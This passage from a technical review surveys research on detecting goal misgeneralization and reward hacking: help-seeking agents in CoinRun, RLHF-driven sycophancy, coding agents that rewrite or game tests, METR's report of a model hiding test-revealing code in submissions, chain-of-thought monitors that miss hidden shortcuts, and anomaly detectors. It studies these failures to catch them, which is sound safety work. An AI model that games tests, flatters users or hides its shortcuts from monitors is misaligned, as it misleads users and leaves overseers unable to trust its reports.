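Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detection directly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places, then ran the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins. At each time step, a rule determined whether the agent got help, in which case the expert's action replaced its own. Trinh and colleagues compared the rules by how often the agent reached the coin for a given share of steps with help, using 1,000 random seeds.

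Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about what to do next. The agent asked for help if:

- the probability of its most likely action was low,
- the logit of that action, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability, was low,
- the probability of the action it had chosen was low,
- the logit of the chosen action was low, or
- the entropy of its action probabilities was high, meaning that they were spread over many actions.

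The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. When the threshold would have flagged 20% of training steps, the agent asked for help on about 20% of steps in the changed levels, and the rates also roughly matched at other thresholds. The agent was therefore about as uncertain overall in the changed levels as in the training levels.

All five rules did better than no help, and about equally well, but they did worse than asking at random at the same rate. The agent rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, possibly because a wall without a coin was also a new combination and affected the agent's choice of action, whereas a coin in the middle did not. Asking only at the wall is too late if the agent's mistake is irreversible.

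Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the game's raw images, and the other used features from the agent's next-to-last layer. The raw-image version was barely better than the action rules. The researchers think this may be because the coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. The version using the agent's features did better, and performed most like random asking. It asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of a coin.

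Asking for help at random is a hard baseline to beat in this test. Any request brings an expert's action, so requests spread over the level guide the agent towards the coin before it can go wrong. The detectors timed their requests no better than chance. This result doesn't give their catch rate, because Trinh and colleagues measured reward, not how many coins in unusual places each detector flagged.

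To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two more policies for deciding when to ask the expert. They trained these policies on the changed levels themselves and with access to the expert, an advantage a real system would not have.

| What the policy saw | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
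| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than the other rules, and better than the expert alone. The policy that received raw images consistently requested help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that received the agent's features requested help near ledges, regardless of the coin. This worked well even without any information about coins, because many coins in the changed levels lay on ledges.

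Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, because the agent could earn its full reward in training without detecting it. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the critic's estimate barely changed when a coin was visible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the second policy may have ignored weak information about coins once ledges were good enough. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, a better novelty score won't help if it is computed from the features of an agent that has learned the wrong goal. A detector that uses raw images has the necessary information, but nothing in the training data shows that the coin matters more than the background.

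Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work at the company Aligned AI, had an agent explore 50 changed levels of the same game without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the images with those from training and produced two hypotheses, that the reward had been for reaching the right-hand end or for reaching the coin. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 59% for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of the two, it got the coin in 65%.

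This method asks for help with the goal when two explanations of the training rewards disagree. Unlike Trinh and colleagues' detectors, it needs images from the new levels in advance. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper tests it only on CoinRun, so it is hard to tell how well it would work elsewhere.

### Other environments and language models

A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods for asking for help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent received a penalty for each request, and the researchers averaged the results over a range of penalties. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

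Rules based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep-SVDD in 10 environments. The comparison may understate Deep-SVDD's performance, because the researchers ran it with default settings. They also trained policies with access to the test environment and the expert, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better with raw observations than with only the agent's features or action probabilities.

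These results are less informative about goal misgeneralization than those of the first study, because most of the agents failed through incompetence. In this version of CoinRun, for example, the levels became harder but the coin did not move. An agent that doesn't know how to make a difficult jump may well be uncertain, and in one of the games an uncertainty rule did as well as the policies with privileged access. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal doesn't have that reason to be uncertain.

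The robot tasks came closest to testing new combinations, because their test objects had unfamiliar shapes and colour combinations. Every method without privileged access scored lower than the weakest policy with it. In a packing task, the best of these methods scored 0.73, while the weakest policy with privileged access scored 0.83.

Controlled evidence from language models is harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralization. Its example from language models is an experiment in which feedback made systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. The proxy in that experiment was flawed, whereas goal misgeneralization means learning the wrong goal from correct rewards.

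New combinations are probably common in language, though, and harder to list than in a maze. Suppose a company trains an assistant to handle refunds, and every large refund in its training data was for a customer with a receipt. The rewards then fit both "approve large refunds" and "approve refunds with receipts". A request for a large refund without a receipt is a new combination, but it is ordinary and uses ordinary words. A detector could flag it if its builder had listed refund size and receipts as features, but nobody can list every pair of facts that might matter in a conversation.

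The problem may grow with the length of the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, warns that a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. A process reward model, one proposed safeguard, scores each step of an agent's work instead of only the result. According to the review, the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step on its own. That evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent that pursues the wrong goal over many steps. In the refund example, the assistant has looked up orders, checked amounts and sent money correctly many times before.

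## Reward hacks that use ordinary actions on ordinary tasks

The refund assistant learned a wrong goal from correct rewards. An AI system can also exploit a flawed reward while doing routine work. For example, it might agree with a user who is wrong or change a number in a test file, and neither the request nor the action would look unusual.

Such hacks arise in three ways. The reward may be wrong on common cases, for example because raters like long or flattering answers. The model may find a rare, high-reward exploit during training, which training then reinforces until it is common. Or an exploit may appear only after training, in a setting that nobody tested. The way a hack arises determines what is novel about it and how long it stays novel.

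| How the hack arises | Relative to the model's outputs before reinforcement learning | Relative to recent training data |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is wrong on common cases | Familiar, but more frequent | Familiar |
| Training amplifies a rare exploit | Novel, if it was rare enough | Novel at first, then familiar |
| The exploit appears in an untested setting | Probably novel | The setting is novel, but the actions may not be |

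### Rewards that are wrong on common cases

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model will score those answers higher.

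Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between getting a high reward and staying close to the original model.

1. Let p be the share of the original model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user's false belief.
2. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales so that all probabilities add up to 1.
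3. The odds of agreement, p/(1 − p), therefore change by a factor of m₁/m₀. Here m₁ is the original model's average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over correcting ones.
4. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose that 20% of the original model's answers agree with the user and the rest correct them, and that rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in both groups. If agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average, optimization with β = 4 raises agreement to 65%. If they score 0.5 lower, agreement falls to 3%. But a reward model that gives corrections higher scores on average can still cause sycophancy if a few agreeing answers get very high scores. If agreeing answers score 0.5 lower on average but have a variance of 1.5, weak optimization (β = 1) reduces agreement to 16%, while β = 4 raises it to 65%.

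In this example, agreement was already an ordinary answer before training, so a detector that flagged every agreeing answer would have a false-alarm rate of 20% on the original model's answers.

To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to factual questions, with phrases such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The average scores came from a different language model's answers, so using them to predict this effect wasn't circular.

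The evidence that people prefer flattery is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

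Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so the bias depends on who rates the responses and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, but under Shapira and colleagues' formula, strong optimization can make a small bias matter. If the two groups' rewards have the same spread and their averages differ by only 0.1, optimization with β = 10 raises agreement from 20% to 40%.

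Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied training in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. They had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the criteria for that value and separately on criteria for its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the models trained on the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%).

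The researchers picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Twenty randomly chosen values pushed in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect is in deployed systems. A novelty detector could also barely detect a difference this small. Inappropriate agreement is only 1.08 times as common in one group of models as in the other, and a standard statistical test would need about 4,300 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

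Ordinary context can have a larger effect than the training did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile before the question. When the profile matched the person asking, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, but a detector that reacted to the presence of a profile would flag both.

Padding answers is a similar hack. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking groups long-windedness with sycophancy as surface features that correlate with high scores and are easier to produce than better reasoning. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, and training raises the average to 260. A detector that flags answers above 320 words would wrongly flag 2.3% of the old answers and flag 16% of the new ones. As with the coding agent's edited tests, the change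 is easier to detect in a batch, because the average of 100 new answers would be ten standard errors too high. That average would show that the model had changed but wouldn't identify the padded answers.

Rewards for code can also be wrong on common cases, even though a program calculates them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts at software tasks from the fine-tuning data for the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the task description covered. Some of these may be honest mistakes that weak tests missed. Either way, a detector that uses this training set as its reference would treat them as normal.

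Better tests are hard to produce automatically. In the same study, language models wrote additional tests to close such gaps, but 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix.

### Rare exploits that training makes common

In reinforcement learning for software engineering, an agent usually receives a copy of a code repository and a description of a problem, and earns its reward if hidden tests pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways to pass without solving the problem. An agent can change or delete the tests, write code that recognizes the test inputs, or make the program exit early with a success status. It can also search its environment for the reference solution.

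Most of these tricks are rare at first. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how they become common. They recorded 325 training runs of two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming puzzles with a deliberate loophole. In one version, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but did not show it the function. The model could write its own run_tests() and earn the full reward if that passed. In another version, the code had to pass only the example tests in the puzzle's description.

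As with best-of-n sampling, more attempts make a rare exploit more likely to turn up. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack before training, a training step with 16 attempts at each of 16 puzzles has a 23% chance of containing at least one hack. With 64 attempts at each puzzle, the chance is 64%. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per puzzle could make hacking take over sooner.

How strongly training reinforces a hack depends on the other attempts at the same puzzle, because the training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the puzzle's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Code that runs earns 0.5, and passing the tests or using the loophole earns another 3.

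| Outcome of 16 attempts at one puzzle | Reward for the hack | Average reward | Signal that reinforces the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 15 failures | 3.5 | 0.69 | 3.9 |
| 1 hack, 12 correct solutions, 3 failures | 3.5 | 2.94 | 0.5 |

The signal is eight times as strong on the puzzle that the model can't solve. This may explain why hacking took over early when training began with the easy puzzles. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard puzzles later in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

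They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner, and onset varied even between runs with identical settings. To predict onset, they built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each puzzle, and how success at one puzzle changes its behaviour on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's onset in eight new set-ups. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each set-up. They also used the simulator to choose orderings of the puzzles that delayed onset by 96.6% on average.

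The simulator can predict only the onset of hacks that the researchers already know how to recognize, and it learns from the same puzzles it makes predictions about. But the training records show that a hack may not stay novel for long. In the version with visible examples, programs with hardcoded outputs were much rarer at first than ordinary wrong solutions, yet they came to dominate training.

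A reward hack may not spread steadily during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models could rewrite the tests. The models' early attempts mostly failed because their own solutions did not pass the tests they had written. They then tried solving the puzzles properly, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests with a different strategy. Someone looking for novelty during the middle phase would conclude that the hacking had stopped.

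A detector that keeps the original model as its reference could in principle flag a hack long after it has become common, but only if it measures a feature that distinguishes the hack from honest solutions. An honest solution may also include its own test function, so Deng and colleagues had to check whether the function was harmful, for example whether it accepted a program that always returns 0. One of the hacks that the simulator identified as most likely to spread returned 0 if the input was 1 and otherwise returned the input unchanged. Such a short program contains nothing strange, and it is a hack only because it doesn't solve the puzzle.

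Another drawback of a fixed reference is that honest training also changes a model. An experiment on mathematics problems compared a model that learned to hack with one trained on the same problems without a loophole. Reasoning length and KL loss, a measure of divergence, changed similarly in both models. A detector that flags any large departure from the original model would therefore flag the honest model too.

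### Detecting hacks by reasoning effort

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, where they looked for a more specific sign of hacking. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that has found a shortcut may be able to give the answer long before its written reasoning reaches it.

To detect reward hacking, TRACE cuts off a model's chain of thought at various points and forces the model to answer each time. It then averages the reward that the forced answers earn. Suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning. Its score is about 0.3. A hacking model that earns 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points scores almost 1. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

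They planted two types of loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. Some prompts gave away the answer, for example by presenting it as the problem's ID number. Other tasks had a faulty grader, which accepted any negative number in mathematics and any code containing the word "else" in programming.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues labeled hacks by checking which responses depended on the loophole. For faulty graders, they regraded the responses with the fault removed. For leaked answers, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and tested whether the model then failed. This is stricter than deleting the leak, because a model that solves the problem should be able to ignore a wrong number. The labels don't depend on how unusual a response looks, so they provide a fair test of a detector. But the method requires knowing the loophole, which developers usually don't.

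The researchers compared TRACE with larger language models that checked the chain of thought for signs of cheating, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flags that are correct. TRACE's F1 was more than 65% higher than the best monitor's in mathematics and more than 30% higher in programming. In one test that mixed problems with and without leaked answers, TRACE came close to a perfect F1 of 1 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

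The monitors failed because the reasoning looked ordinary. One model kept its usual reasoning and only put a minus sign in front of the final answer. Another made an arithmetic error near the end that produced the leaked number. TRACE had an F1 above 0.8 even when only a quarter of the training problems contained a leaked answer.

Like a novelty detector, TRACE compares a response with the original model's behaviour. But it measures a single feature, chosen because shortcuts take less effort, and counts departures in only one direction. Its threshold would be too high if the original model already hacked. A model that learns to write long reasoning about easy problems would also raise its score without cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model trained to keep its TRACE score low would learn to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning. Other detectors look for reward-hacked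 outputs as outliers in a model's internal representations.

### Exploits in untested settings

An exploit may appear only after a model leaves training. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, and it detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

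The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

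Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, because METR had detected cheating in every run on them. A detector that used the model's own runs on those tasks as its reference would treat cheating as normal, while one that used honest human work might flag the same runs. In one task, making intermediate submissions was routine, but the model hid code in them that revealed information about the hidden tests.

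This is the most favourable case for novelty detection, because the developers have not yet seen the exploit in this environment. The behaviour may not have been new to the model, however. METR does not discuss in its post whether similar tricks had earned rewards during training. If they had, the model was applying a familiar habit to a new task. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of task instructions affect how often models cheat. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

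### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early direct test of whether anomaly detection can catch reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 response, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. For five of the proxies, more capable policies did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly when a larger policy switched to a different strategy.

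In a traffic task that Laidlaw and colleagues use as an example, average speed was the proxy for short commutes. A car controlled by a small policy merged onto the highway and slowed the others a little. A larger policy stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped car's passengers never arrived. The hack used an ordinary action, stopping, in an ordinary situation, waiting on a ramp.

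Whether a policy is hacking its reward can be debatable. In the COVID task, the proxy ignored political cost, and the larger policy imposed restrictions before hospitals began to fill, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions without visible signs of infection, but a health official might prefer to act early.

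Their detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations, rather than checking whether the situations are novel.

1. Choose a small or medium-sized policy whose true reward people have checked and found acceptable.
2. Run the policy under suspicion, and at regular intervals record the probabilities that it assigns to each action.
3. Calculate the probabilities that the trusted policy would assign in the same situation.
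4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances over the whole run, by taking either their average or their range, to get one score for the policy.

One of their measures is the Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all actions, where P and Q are the probabilities the two policies give an action. It is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy merges 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time, and the other policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. Both policies sometimes stop, but stopping counts as unusual here because the trusted policy would usually merge. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the KL divergence of each policy from the midpoint between them.

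Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on five tasks. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so 50% is guessing.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
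| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The detector based on average Jensen–Shannon divergence had the best result in the table, 88.9% on the bottleneck task, but scored 45.2% on the COVID task, slightly worse than guessing. On the task with the stopped car, both detectors that averaged distances were close to guessing. The trusted policy there was a tiny network with one layer of four units, so it may have been a poor baseline. Distances also measure only how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so a policy that drives better can score as high as one that drives worse.

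The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The bottleneck task had nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, and the detector ranked 24 of the 27 pairs correctly. With so few policies, random guessing would give an AUROC with a standard deviation of 20 points, so 88.9% is just under two standard deviations above chance. The 45.2% on the COVID task is indistinguishable from guessing, and the 88.1% in the same row is the best of three detectors tried on 13 policies. One of the researchers also labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier than it would be in practice.

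## Looking for unusual computation behind ordinary inputs

Pan and colleagues compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. One can also compare the computations that produce the actions. An input and the model's output can both look ordinary even though the model reached the output in a way that never occurred on the data people checked. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for such cases. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not report.

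### A diamond in a vault

Suppose that several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model may predict that the cameras will keep showing a diamond because the real one will still be there, or because a robber will replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same either way. ARC proposes a way to tell the two cases apart.

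1. Collect situations in which the diamond stays on camera and people are sure that it really is there.
2. Explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a steady image in these situations. For example, the cameras may pick up light reflected from atoms whose arrangement doesn't change.
3. When the model predicts a steady image in a new situation, check whether the same explanation applies.
4. Flag the situation if it does not.

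A video of a diamond normally stays steady because small disturbances don't move the diamond's atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays steady because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation fails even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom, because the swap was a large disturbance that happened to leave everything as it was.

Here is a simplified example of what such a detector would measure. Suppose the score for "diamond visible" is 10a + 10b, where a is 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will be in place and b is 1 if it predicts that someone will feed the cameras a recording. In the trusted data, a is 1 in 90% of cases and b is always 0, so the average score is 9. A new situation with a = 0 and b = 1 scores 10, the same as 90% of the trusted cases. But relative to the average, a lowers the score by 9 and b raises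 it by 10, so the high score comes entirely from b, which never contributed to the score in the trusted data.

This method looks for unusual handling of an input by the model, rather than unusual inputs. ARC notes that a model may behave anomalously on a harmless-looking input and normally on a strange one. A detector using this method could accept Guérin and colleagues' brightened cat image, which the network still labelled correctly.

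Nobody has yet built this detector as described, because step 2 requires a precise definition of "explanation". ARC was working on one and thought a method from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, was a plausible alternative. It also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Researchers have therefore replaced the explanation with a statistical description of the model's internal values on trusted data, and they flag inputs whose values are far from it. This has the same limits as measuring distance in feature space, because the detector can only use the information in the features.

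### Language models with two ways of answering

To test the idea, researchers need a model that can reach its answers in two ways. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned language models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer. The detector had to identify when the model was using that rule.

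In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose point out a flaw in the original test. The detector's trusted data contained only Alice prompts, and a model's activations (its internal values while it processes a text) reflect the name as well as the reasoning. A detector could therefore do well by flagging every prompt without "Alice" in it.

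Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on the other twelve and on twelve Bob-like names. Every test name was new to the detectors, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. On Mistral 7B, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance then did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. Part of the earlier success had apparently come from detecting new names.

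The trusted prompts also came from the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test prompts came from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy cases.

Johnston and colleagues tested two kinds of detector on two fine-tuned models. Online detectors used only the trusted data, as a safeguard must to catch a problem the first time. Offline detectors could also use the unlabelled test prompts. The best offline method rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more. Its AUROC averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best online averages were 0.852 and 0.762.

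If normal and anomalous scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.936 would mean catching about 43% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.791 would mean catching about 12%. The offline method also benefits from a test set with many Bob-like prompts, because a few anomalies would add little variation for it to find.

Averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for four tasks on which both models learned to answer in two ways.

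| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Even the best detector for sentiment, chosen after the results were known, did poorly. No method worked on every task and model. Results were worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to show a trend.

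The result that best supports ARC's idea comes from questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. On these, the best offline detector still averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, although neither the question nor the answer showed which method the model had used. But the detector may have responded to the model's representation of the name rather than to the faulty reasoning, because the model has to represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like before it can choose a method.

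Johnston and colleagues also tried features that come closer to explaining the network's answer, by estimating how much it would change if part of the network's activity were replaced with its average. Detectors based on these features were worse overall, though they sometimes beat chance where the others did not. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* similarly reports that no such method consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Methods that scored whole batches did better than those that scored one case at a time.

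### Reward hacks as outliers inside a reward model

A detector can also examine the reward model used in RLHF. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM that first compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers. It uses an information bottleneck, which trains these numbers to predict which answer people prefer and penalizes any other information they carry about the text.

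They then compared a language model's answers after reinforcement learning with reference answers from the earlier version, which had only had supervised training on example conversations. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers were consistently outliers in InfoRM's compressed space, with much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal answers, which stayed close to those of the supervised model.

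Miao and colleagues assume that the reference answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, and flag an answer if fewer than 1% of reference answers would be at least as far from the average. With 128 numbers per answer, a typical reference answer is about 11.3 from the average and the threshold is about 13.0. To make the assumption hold approximately, they first remove the most distant reference answers, so the false-alarm rate on all of the supervised model's answers may be above 1%.

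When the language model trained on an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues also reduced the reward in proportion to the distance, much as Yu and colleagues had penalized unusual answers. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and those of one trained without it in 16.3%; the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, the difference was smaller, at 28.2% to 24.2%.

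The method depends on several conditions:

- **The compressed space.** In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks.
- **The distance measure.** In a comparison on one model and dataset, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance separated the hacked answers clearly.
- **The kind of hack.** Repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant answers are departures from what a supervised model usually writes. GPT-4's criteria did not include flattery or a well-written wrong answer.
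- **The reference.** Sycophancy that is already common in the supervised model's answers is normal by this measure.

### A detector trained on exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on examples of hacks. A language model called the Hacker learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a classifier called the Auditor. The Auditor learned to use the reward model's internal values to tell the Hacker's exploits from answers that people had preferred.

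Not every high-reward answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues chose training examples using the score (1 − C) × G. G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards. C measures how closely the step from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction of the step from the rejected answer to the preferred one in the reward model's internal space. If the rejected answer earns 0.2, the preferred one 0.6 and the Hacker's 1.0, G is 1. If C is 0.9, the score is 0.1, and the Hacker's answer is probably just better. If C is 0.2, the score is 0.8, and the answer probably earned its reward in some other way.

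The Auditor's AUROC averaged 0.82 over sycophancy, padded answers and code that games its tests. When Beigi and colleagues treated all of the Hacker's answers as exploits, the average was 0.74. They also report that the Auditor misclassified 4.4% to 8.6% of genuine and exploitative answers, depending on the task. These error rates imply an average AUROC of at least 0.88, so they must come from an easier test.

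During ordinary reinforcement learning, Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 36.4% and the test gaming rate from 56.9% to 18.4%. Before reinforcement learning, the rates had been 34.1% and 3.8%, so the Auditor prevented most of the increase in sycophancy but did not remove the sycophancy already present.

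The Auditor learns from normal cases and from examples of failures that the Hacker supplies, so this is not pure novelty detection. But the Auditor may miss exploits unlike those the Hacker found. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from test gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

A Hacker trained only to game tests also became more sycophantic, with a sycophancy rate of 58.7% compared with 36.2% for the original model. An Auditor trained on the same task would have had trouble detecting this change.

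Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If people preferred flattering answers, the Auditor's examples of genuine quality would include those answers.

### How clean the trusted data must be

All these methods need reference data in which the bad mechanism is absent or rare. ARC assumes a dataset with no tampering, and Johnston and colleagues used only Alice-like answers. We can estimate how much contamination in the reference data a distance-based detector tolerates.

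Suppose a detector uses 128 features. In every case, 127 of them are independent and normally distributed. The last is 1 when the bad mechanism is at work and 0 otherwise. If a share c of the trusted cases use the bad mechanism, the last feature has a variance of c(1 − c). It adds (1 − c)/c to the squared Mahalanobis distance of each bad case, while the other features add about 127, give or take 16. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%.

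| Share of trusted cases that use the bad mechanism | Added squared distance | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 49 | 70% |
| 5% | 19 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 20% | 4 | 2% |

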